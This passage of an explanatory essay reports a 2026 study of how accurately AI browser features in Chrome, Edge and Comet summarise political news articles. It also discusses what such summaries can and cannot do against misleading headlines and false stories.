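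The chatbot's advice was also unusually accurate, because the researchers had already removed the six of 55 items it got wrong. If people learn little from explanations that are nearly always right, they are unlikely to learn more from Aletheia's.

### Browsers that summarise the article

Some browsers now offer to summarise the article on the page. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested three of them early that year: Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, from the AI company Perplexity. They collected summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A language model, GPT-5.5, compared each sentence of each summary with the article, and its judgements agreed with those of human checkers 94% of the time.

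| Browser | Sentences the article supports | Sentences the article contradicts | Sentences that can't be checked against the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% |

Most of the errors were minor, such as loose wording or background information that wasn't in the article but tended to be true. Fewer than 1% of sentences contained invented claims. The hand-checked summaries averaged about ten sentences, so if contradictions fell at random, about one summary in five would contain at least one. Contradictions probably cluster in certain articles, so the true share may be lower.

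The summaries were also calmer than the articles. They were less angry for 56% of the articles that expressed anger, and they left out the clickbait or sensational writing for 87% of the articles that had it. About 31% of politically slanted articles got a more neutral summary. The browsers softened praise of Republicans more often (41% of such articles) than criticism of them (23%), although Xia and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects how the articles expressed those views. Summaries of the most engaging articles were usually less engaging than the articles themselves.

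These are effects on the text. Xia and colleagues didn't test whether summaries change what people believe, which articles they open or how much they trust the news, and they call for experiments to find out.

Unlike a warning, a summary restates an article without judging it. The 82.8% measures faithfulness to the article, so a summary of the garlic story, like a faithful headline, would repeat the false claim. It might even make the story more convincing. In Rony's experiment, headlines became much more credible without their emotional wording, and a browser that removes anger and sensationalism from a false article also removes some of the signs that might have made readers suspicious.

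Summaries are better suited to headlines that don't match their articles. The summary of the story about the public pool should say that the council had only commissioned a study. But the browser wouldn't point out the mismatch, so readers would have to notice it themselves. They would also have to open the article first, because these features summarise the page already on the screen.

Mistakes in summaries also have different consequences from mistakes in warnings. A summary doesn't label an article misleading, so it can't raise a false alarm, and its error rate doesn't depend on how many headlines are misleading. But a mistaken summary misinforms readers, and those who rely on summaries instead of reading the articles are the least likely to find out.

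A browser could compare its summary of an article with the headline and flag any contradiction. This is close to the method Li and colleagues used to find misleading previews. To warn readers before they click, the browser would have to summarise every article linked from the front page.
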